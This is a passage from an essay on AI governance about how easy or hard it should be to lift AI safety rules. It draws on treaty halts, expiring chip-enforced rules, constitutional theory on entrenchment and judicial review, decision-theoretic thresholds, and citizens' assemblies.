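If the United States and China could not agree that the conditions had been met, the halt proposed by Scher and colleagues would continue, while Finke's treaty would expire. A halt without an expiry date is safer if the danger is real but the experts are slow to agree, and worse if AI becomes safe but one government keeps blocking its development for other reasons, such as protecting a military advantage.

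Either plan could fail if one of the two leading countries left. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The remaining country would therefore have little reason to keep its limits for long.

### Chips whose rules expire

Governments could also build an expiry date into the chips that train AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a proposed security processor that would check what an AI chip is doing and enforce rules agreed between countries. For example, it might block the chip from being used to train a very large model that had not passed certain safety tests.

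Each set of rules on the chips would last for a limited time, such as three months. All the approvers, probably major countries or groups of countries, would have to sign any new rules with a digital key. If the old rules expired without a replacement, the chips would shut down or fall back to a stricter baseline that still allowed small computations. Expiry would therefore restrict developers further, unlike a sunset clause in a statute, which frees them when legislators do nothing.

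Requiring unanimity for every renewal would give each approver the power to shut down everyone's AI industry. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest letting a majority extend the existing rules. With three approvers, this would work as follows:

| Signatures before the rules expire | What the chips do |
|---|---|
| All three sign new rules | Apply the new rules |
| Two sign an extension | Keep the old rules |
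| One or none signs an extension | Shut down or use the stricter baseline |

A majority requirement would let two countries refuse to extend the rules until the third made concessions. Letting a single country grant an extension would prevent this but make cheating easier. A country could publicly approve stricter rules, then secretly extend the old ones on chips in its own data centers. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could report which rules they are using, though a government might hide some chips and claim to have lost them.

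They also consider a ratchet, under which rules could only loosen over time. Chip owners would be safe from new demands, and governments might accept very strict rules at the start if they knew nobody could tighten them further. But regulators could not respond to a newly discovered danger, or force owners to install a security repair.

All of this would be hard to build. A chip cannot always detect whether a calculation is dangerous, since the danger often depends on how people use the result. Aarne and Petrie expect the stricter baseline to be especially difficult in early versions, which might have to shut down completely instead. A sudden shutdown could interrupt hospitals or other services that depend on AI, so governments would face heavy pressure to extend the old rules even if those rules had become unsafe.

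Countries could still leave. A country able to make its own AI chips could start producing them without the security processor, though its existing chips would continue to follow the shared rules. It would need time to produce enough new chips to matter, and other countries could use that time to respond if they detected the production.

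## Should overrides be easy or hard? The democratic and constitutional arguments

An override is easy if a bare majority can pass it in one vote, and hard if it requires a larger majority, a second vote or a court's consent. Legislators entrench a rule when they make it harder to change than an ordinary law. Entrenchment protects everything in the rule, including its mistakes, so two people who fear AI equally may disagree about whether to entrench AI rules.

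### The living and the dead

In a September 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson asked whether one generation has the right to bind another. He answered that it does not, because "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is a right to use property without using it up, so the living may enjoy the earth but may not leave their debts to the next generation.

Jefferson used a French table of deaths to work out how long a majority's decisions could last. He calculated that half the people over 21 at any given time would be dead within 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this up to 19 years and concluded that every law and constitution should expire by then. He did not think the power to repeal laws was an adequate substitute, because factions capture legislatures, bribes corrupt them, and every proposal has to pass several checks.

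In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790), Madison replied that each generation inherits improvements as well as debts. Some debts, such as the cost of repelling an invader, benefit future generations as well as the living, and he thought the United States had perhaps taken on its debt mainly for posterity. He also warned that if all laws expired together, property rights would lapse and people would fight over whether to restore them. He preferred to assume that people who leave a law in place have tacitly accepted it.

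This "dead hand" objection is weak against a young AI statute. California passed SB 53 in 2025, and most people who were adults in the state then will still be alive 19 years later. The objection is stronger against a constitutional ban or a treaty with no end date. For AI, the greater worry is that lawmakers' knowledge will go out of date, possibly within two years.

Jefferson's principle can also support restrictions. Madison liked it as "a salutary curb on the living generation" when that generation was tempted to burden its successors. Publishing a dangerous model's weights is irreversible, so it binds later generations more tightly than a statute they can repeal.

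### Early rules and early mistakes

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that lawmakers tend to overreact to new technologies, such as the printing press, the elevator and the chatbot. Lawmakers cannot predict how a technology will develop. Large companies help write the detailed rules, which smaller rivals then struggle to follow. Agencies may also be slow to revise a rule because rulemaking has become laborious and legally risky. Premature regulation can therefore lock in early designs and protect the companies that are already ahead.

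Dickinson would rather rely on general law, such as the law of fraud, contracts and negligence. But general law works mostly by compensating people after an injury, which would be of little use after a catastrophe. Legislators who pass AI-specific rules could take the warning about lock-in as a reason to make them easy to amend. Easy amendment would not prevent corporate influence, however, because a company strong enough to shape a rule may also be strong enough to have it removed, as the lobbying over Colorado's first AI act suggests.

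### May's theorem

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that simple majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that meets all of these conditions:

- It always gives a result, which may be a tie.
- It treats voters equally, so only the number of votes on each side matters.
- It treats the options equally, so if every voter switches sides, the result switches too.
- It responds to each vote, so if an option is tied or ahead and one voter moves toward it, that option wins.

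Suppose 100 legislators split 50–50 over whether to lift an AI rule. If they all switched sides, the count would still be 50–50, so the result would have to stay the same. But the method treats the options equally, so the result would also have to reverse. Only a tie meets both requirements. If one legislator then moves toward lifting the rule, lifting wins, and further votes for it cannot change that.

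A two-thirds requirement for lifting the rule fails the third condition. If 60 legislators want to lift the rule and 40 want to keep it, the rule stays, and it still stays if they all switch sides. The requirement favors the status quo, so anyone who proposes it needs to justify it.

The theorem does not show that the options should always be treated equally. Madison thought that majority rule came from an agreement made for convenience rather than from a law of nature, and that a society could agree to require more than a majority. Congress already does so through the Senate's 60-vote requirement.

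May's result also covers only two options, while legislators often have three. Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, point out that majority voting can then go round in circles. Imagine three equal groups deciding what to do about a strict AI rule:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Repeal | Weaken | Keep |
| B | Weaken | Keep | Repeal |
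| C | Keep | Repeal | Weaken |

Group C might prefer repeal to a weak rule because it thinks a weak rule would give the public false confidence. Two groups prefer repealing the rule to weakening it, two prefer weakening it to keeping it, and two prefer keeping it to repealing it. The majority therefore has no single view to follow, and whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the outcome.

### The cost of changing the law

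One reason to favor the status quo is that any change costs money. *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment* (Gilbert 2019) shows that this cost can make majority rule wasteful even when nobody feels strongly. Suppose a new rule would be worth $10 each to 51 people and would cost 49 others $10 each. Society would gain $20. If everyone must also spend $1 to adapt, the 51 still gain $9 each and vote for the change, but the 49 lose $11 each, and society loses $80 overall.

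The losers from a change in the law could in theory pay the winners to drop it, so Gilbert finds the case for entrenchment strongest when such bargaining is difficult. The case is weaker when adapting to a small change costs as much as adapting to a large one. An outdated law then needs one large change, but entrenchment encourages small ones.

The handful of large frontier AI developers can bargain with legislators fairly easily, so they need this protection less than the millions of people whom a safety rule covers. Building an incident-reporting system probably costs about the same whether the law requires a little information or a lot, so a legislature that has to revise a reporting duty should do it thoroughly and rarely.

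### Who should have the last word, judges or legislators?

Judges can override a majority without winning a public vote. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, Waldron (2006) argues that judges should not have the final say over legislation in a healthy democracy. He assumes that elections and courts work reasonably well, and that most citizens take rights seriously but disagree in good faith about what those rights are.

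Waldron sees no reason to think judges identify rights more accurately than legislators. He believes courts often avoid the real moral question by arguing about precedents and the wording of old texts. He also imagines a citizen asking why the people who made a decision she dislikes were entitled to make it. A legislature can answer that she had an equal vote in choosing its members, who then voted as equals. The nine justices of the US Supreme Court represent nobody, but they also decide by majority vote, so five can outvote four.

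Waldron's argument fits the dispute over AI disclosure well, because people can reasonably disagree about whether requiring a company to publish a safety framework violates its freedom of speech. In the Ninth Circuit's climate case, California's requirement that companies report their own emissions survived by a single judge's vote. Waldron would ask why that judge's view should count for more than the legislature's.

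The usual argument for judicial override is that courts protect minorities from the tyranny of the majority. Waldron replies that losing a vote is not in itself tyranny. He worries mainly about cases in which the people who lose the vote are also those whose rights it wrongly denies. Large AI developers may well lose votes on laws that burden them, but so do most regulated industries, and few minorities have as much money for lobbying. To fit Waldron's concern, developers would also have to show that the law wrongly denies them a right.

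In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), John Hart Ely argued that courts should keep the political process open and protect groups shut out of it, but leave most other choices to elected officials. A judge who followed Ely would probably strike down a law banning criticism of AI policy, because it would make bad rules harder to change. The judge would have less reason to strike down SB 53, because its opponents can campaign for repeal.

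Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, accepts for the sake of argument that courts are no better than legislatures at identifying rights. He thinks courts should still have a veto, because violating a right is usually a worse mistake than protecting one too generously. Courts have a different perspective and may notice a violation that the legislature missed. He compares this arrangement to a criminal jury, in which a single member can prevent a conviction.

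Fallon's argument assumes that legislation threatens rights more often than a lack of legislation does. That assumption may not hold for AI, since a company could do the harm while the government did nothing. He also sees little use for an extra judicial veto where fundamental rights conflict. If a safety rule restricts a developer's speech to protect other people's lives, a court that protects the speech too strongly leaves those people with too little protection. And if California repealed SB 53, a court's power to veto legislation would do little to help the public, because no statute would remain to enforce.

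A chance for review may be valuable even if it rarely changes the outcome. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, cites research showing that people more readily accept unfavorable decisions if authorities explain their reasons. He wants rules on AI to allow a credible "second look", with accessible challenges, impartial review and effective remedies. A developer might accept a strict rule more willingly if it could ask for a review on a known date, even with little hope of winning.

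### Ulysses and the mast

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast so he can hear the Sirens without steering toward them. The political theorist Jon Elster used the story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) to explain why a rational person might limit their later choices. A society could similarly entrench a rule while it is calm, because it expects to be tempted later.

Stephen Holmes, another political theorist, added that limits can make a government more capable. Fixed rules about elections and lawmaking let people govern together without first arguing about procedure. Constitutions can also take a divisive question off the agenda so legislators can deal with other business.

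In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster became more doubtful that constitutions are a form of self-binding, because constitution-makers often bind other people instead of themselves. Waldron objects that the Ulysses story suits only a society that wants protection from a lapse of judgment, and does not justify stopping people who have thought again and honestly changed their minds.

Suppose a legislature bans releasing the weights of the most capable models. Two years later a foreign company publishes a powerful model, and within a week 55% of legislators want to lift the ban. They might be panicking, or they might have good new evidence that the ban is pointless. A two-thirds requirement would stop them in both cases. A compulsory six-month wait would stop them only if their majority did not last, which is closer to what Ulysses wanted, since he asked to be restrained only while the temptation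 lasted.

### Can a legislature bind its successors?

The US Supreme Court accepts the basic principle that one legislature cannot bind the next. In *Newton v. Commissioners* (1879), it held that Ohio's legislature could move a county seat that an earlier law had "permanently established" in the town of Canfield. If Congress passed an AI statute that required a two-thirds vote for repeal, a later Congress could, under this principle, still repeal it by a simple majority.

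Posner and Vermeule argue that courts and scholars should abandon the principle that a legislature cannot bind its successors. Their example is a law that bans bicycles in a park and requires a two-thirds majority to lift the ban. A later simple majority might try to repeal the two-thirds clause first and then the ban, but the drafters can prevent this by requiring a two-thirds majority to repeal the clause as well.

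The usual objection to entrenchment is that it gives past majorities too much power over present ones. Posner and Vermeule reply that legislatures already control the future in ways that nobody considers unconstitutional. A legislature that dislikes bicycles could replace a park's concrete paths with gravel, and a later majority would have to pay to pave them again. They also see a sunset clause as the mirror image of entrenchment, because it stops a later legislature from keeping a law by doing nothing.

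Posner and Vermeule also list several benefits of entrenchment. A government that can bind itself can make believable promises, and people can plan around a law that will last. This would matter to a developer that spent heavily on a required safety system and then had to compete with rivals after a sudden repeal. Posner and Vermeule argue only that later legislators have a legal duty to obey an entrenched law, not that judges should necessarily enforce it.

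The comparison with gravel describes entrenchment better than it justifies it. A later majority that wants bicycles can pave the paths if it values cycling enough to pay for the work, but it cannot remove a two-thirds requirement by spending money. Levinson and Sachs (2015) call the gravel kind of entrenchment functional and the two-thirds kind formal, and they doubt that the law has good grounds for policing only the formal kind. A legislature could entrench AI safety functionally by funding test laboratories and the training of inspectors, because a later majority would be reluctant to waste that investment.

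*Symmetric Entrenchment* (Rappaport and McGinnis 2003) defends the traditional principle that a legislature cannot bind its successors. It argues that the framers of the Constitution adopted the principle from English practice, and that without it a bare majority in Congress could in effect pass constitutional amendments. Posner and Vermeule, who reject the principle, cite Madison's letter to Jefferson, which mentions laws that a legislature cannot revoke at will, while their critics cite other early comments by Madison.

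Rappaport and McGinnis would usually allow entrenchment only if legislators need the same supermajority to pass a measure as to repeal it. Under this test, an AI moratorium that takes 67 of 100 senators to lift would also need 67 to pass. The supermajority requirement should filter out badly designed or partisan measures before they become hard to remove.

Their test is fair to later majorities, but it would not necessarily entrench the strictest rules. The senates of New York and Colorado each voted to weaken an AI law with only one vote against, a margin that would easily have met a two-thirds requirement. A rule that imposes heavy costs on a powerful industry will seldom win that much support, even if it prevents more harm than a weaker rule.

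### People who have no vote

May's conditions require a voting rule to treat all voters equally, but they do not specify who should be a voter. An American decision on superintelligence would also affect foreigners and future people, who would have no part in making it. Ely noted a similar problem within the United States, where a state's legislators do not answer to people in other states. He argued that the Constitution protects such people indirectly, by making the state treat them much like its own residents.

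Germany's Federal Constitutional Court went further in March 2021, when it held that the country's climate law was partly unconstitutional. The law left too many emission cuts until after 2030, when they would severely restrict the freedom of people who were young in 2021. The court told parliament to set targets for the years after 2030, and parliament did so within months. The court also heard claims from people living in Bangladesh and Nepal but found no breach of any duty toward them.

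Another approach is to appoint an official to speak for future people. Israel's parliament created such a post in 2001, and its holder could ask for time to comment on bills. Parliament did not appoint a successor after the first term ended in 2006. An official who depends on the current majority cannot protect future people from that majority for long.

Lazar and Pascal (2023) warn in *AGI and Democracy* that if AI governed better than humans do, people might let it set priorities and make decisions until they could no longer take that power back. A majority that allowed this would deprive later majorities of the power it had used. Even a strict believer in majority rule therefore has a reason to make loosening overrides hard when they would risk this outcome. Lazar and Pascal also reject the assumption that companies may build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches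 humans at every cognitive task, unless someone stops them. They want the public to decide first whether it should exist.

A supermajority requirement is an indirect way to help people without a vote. It gives a veto to a minority of those who do have a vote, and their interests may be quite different. If a two-thirds rule covered every change, 34 of 100 senators could block a new safety rule that most foreigners wanted.

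People in different countries also disagree about whether AI rules should be national or international. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and asked them to choose between hypothetical regulations. On average, respondents picked a regulation that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than one that put innovation first. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules to national ones. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference, so support for international rules was weakest in the two countries that lead in AI. The questions concerned AI in workplaces, policing and war, so the results are only indirect evidence of views on frontier models.

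### How sure should legislators be before they lift a rule?

A difference in the size of the possible mistakes can justify caution about lifting a rule. Call the loss from wrongly lifting it L, the loss from wrongly keeping it c, and the chance that lifting it is safe p. Each choice then has an expected loss:

- lifting the rule: (1 − p) × L
- keeping the rule: p × c

Lifting is the better choice when (1 − p) × L is less than p × c, or equivalently, when p is greater than L/(L + c).

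| Size of the losses | Lift only if the chance that it is safe exceeds |
|---|---|
| L equals c | 50% |
| L is 3 times c | 75% |
| L is 9 times c | 90% |
| L is 99 times c | 99% |
| c is 99 times L | 1% |

Suppose wrongly keeping a rule would cost $1 billion and wrongly lifting it would cost $99 billion. If there is a 95% chance that lifting the rule is safe, the expected loss is $4.95 billion from lifting it and $0.95 billion from keeping it, so legislators should keep it even though it is very probably unnecessary.

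The 99% in the table is a level of confidence, not the share of legislators who must agree. Criminal juries show the difference. Fallon says that most people would rather free three, five or perhaps nine guilty defendants than convict one innocent person. By the formula, jurors should then be at least 75%, 83% or 90% sure of guilt. The reasonable-doubt standard sets this level of confidence, and a separate rule requires the jury's vote to be unanimous.

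If 100 legislators are each 95% sure that lifting the $99 billion rule is safe, all 100 should vote to keep it. If the two losses were equal and each legislator were 51% sure, all 100 should vote to lift it, so a unanimous vote can reflect very little confidence. If legislators already require 99% confidence before voting to lift the rule, adding a two-thirds requirement counts the same danger twice. The requirement makes more sense if legislators are likely to underestimate L, for example because most of the victims would live abroad. If they ignored 90% of the $99 billion loss for that reason, they would lift the rule at 91% confidence instead of 99%.

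Votes can still provide evidence about safety. The 18th-century mathematician Condorcet studied groups whose members judge independently and are each right more often than not. Suppose 100 legislators judge this way, each with a 60% chance of being right, and lifting the rule initially seems as likely to be safe as unsafe. Each vote in the majority's lead multiplies the odds that the majority is right by 1.5. A vote of 56 to 44, a lead of 12, therefore gives odds of about 130 to 1, or a probability of just over 99%. But legislators usually follow their parties, so a large majority may represent only a few independent opinions.

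The calculation favors restrictions whether or not they are already law. If L is 99 times c, legislators should also adopt a new restriction whenever the chance that AI is safe without it falls below 99%. The calculation therefore does not support requiring a supermajority for all changes, which would make rules as hard to strengthen as to weaken.

The result reverses if delay causes the larger loss. A rule might hold up medicines that would save many lives, or let a less careful rival build the same system first. Suppose L is $99 billion, but there is an 80% chance that a foreign company would cause the disaster anyway. Lifting the rule adds an expected loss of only a fifth of L, or $19.8 billion. If wrongly keeping it would cost $20 billion because a careful developer lost its lead, the required confidence falls from 99% to about 50%. People who agree on how dangerous AI is can therefore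 reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about how likely a rival is to cause the disaster anyway.

Both losses are hard to estimate. Counting every future life that extinction would prevent can make L so large that no evidence would justify lifting a rule, and counting every future life that AI might improve can make c just as large. Legislators can often avoid this dispute by deciding for only a year at a time. Wrongly keeping the rule then causes one year's delay, and they will know more when they vote again.

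### Designs between easy and hard

Canada lets courts review laws without always giving them the last word. Under section 33 of its Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the "notwithstanding clause", Parliament or a provincial legislature can declare that a law will operate despite certain rights, including free expression. The declaration lapses after five years unless the legislature renews it. Elections must be held at least every five years, so voters can replace the legislature's members before any renewal.

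If Canada's parliament required AI developers to publish safety frameworks and the courts held that this violated free expression, parliament could use section 33 to keep the requirement in force for five years. The clause would then reverse a judicial override that loosened the rules. It could also protect an abusive law, such as a ban on publishing criticism of AI policy. The United States would need a constitutional amendment to adopt such a clause, and the clause would not stop a legislature from repealing a good rule.

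Canada's experience suggests that elections only sometimes restrain use of the notwithstanding clause. In November 2022 Ontario used it to ban a strike by school workers, then repealed the law within two weeks after other unions threatened to join the protest. Quebec used it in 2019 for a law that bars teachers, judges and some other public employees from wearing religious symbols at work. The government won reelection in 2022, and the legislature renewed its use of the clause in 2024. The Quebec law mainly burdens religious minorities, who have fewer votes than its supporters.

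Another design requires two votes with an election in between, as Sweden has long done for constitutional amendments. Suppose a US state applied it to any loosening of its frontier AI law. A legislature that voted for repeal in March 2027 would have to vote for it again after the November 2028 election. Voters would have time to respond, and a simple majority could still loosen the law if it lasted. However, a harmful rule would stay in force for nearly two years. The legislature could limit the harm by letting the regulator grant temporary exemptions, though a regulator that granted them freely could undo the rule without any vote. The state would also have to put the two-vote requirement in its constitution, since a later legislature could repeal an ordinary law that imposed it.

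Legislators could also set a lower threshold for tightening a rule than for loosening it. If L is much larger than c, this option follows most directly from the calculation above. California voters adopted a similar arrangement in 2020 with Proposition 24, a privacy initiative. The legislature can amend it by simple majority if the amendment furthers its purpose of protecting privacy, but otherwise needs the voters' approval. Unequal thresholds can also make a burden harder to increase than to reduce, as when the US House of Representatives adopted a rule requiring a three-fifths vote to raise income tax rates but not to cut them.

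If 51 of 100 legislators can tighten an AI rule but loosening it takes 60, a temporary majority can impose a mistake that 59 later legislators cannot correct. This would also fail Rappaport and McGinnis's test, because passing a restriction would take fewer votes than removing it. Developers would fight every new restriction harder because they would know it was hard to remove, so the legislature might pass fewer of them.

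Somebody would also have to decide which changes count as loosening. Raising a compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 operations clearly does. Replacing the threshold with a test of dangerous capabilities would loosen the rule for some developers and tighten it for others. The EU's Omnibus both postponed some duties and added new bans. A court would probably have to classify such a law, which would again involve the judges a majority might have hoped to avoid. Unequal voting thresholds therefore work best for a rule that is a single number or a simple ban.

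Citizens' assemblies bring ordinary people into the decision without asking everyone to study it. An assembly is a group of people, usually chosen by lot to resemble the population, who hear experts, discuss a question and make recommendations. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposes a worldwide process in three tiers:

1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should not do. AI models combine the answers into a draft within months.
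2. People from around the world discuss and correct the draft online, with AI systems moderating.
3. Countries and regions hold citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. A global assembly then approves, amends or replaces the draft.

AI companies have some experience with consulting the public. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans for principles and trained a model on them. Landemore reports that this model was less biased in some areas than Anthropic's standard model. In 2022, Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries for online discussions of harassment in virtual reality. These trials show that large consultations are practical, but the companies chose the questions and could ignore the answers. Lazar and Pascal criticize such projects in general for offering democratic input without democratic control.

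Landemore admits that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, since chatbot users do not represent humanity and the models' values are often more extreme than most people's. The final text, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, would not be legally binding, and governments could ignore it with some damage to their reputations. The process could not override an AI law by itself, but it could give a legislature better evidence than a poll would about whether a restriction on superintelligence had lost public support. Companies that want the restriction lifted should not run the process.

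A national citizens' assembly can have more effect if a binding vote follows. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalizing abortion, and the next year 66.4% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. In March 2024, however, Irish voters rejected two amendments on family and care that were based on another assembly's work, after the government had changed the wording.

An assembly of 160 citizens in British Columbia proposed a new voting system in 2004. A year later 57.7% of voters supported it, but the provincial government had required 60%, so the old system stayed. In a second referendum in 2009, 39% supported the new system. The 60% requirement had blocked a majority but had also kept the province from adopting a system that most voters rejected four years later.
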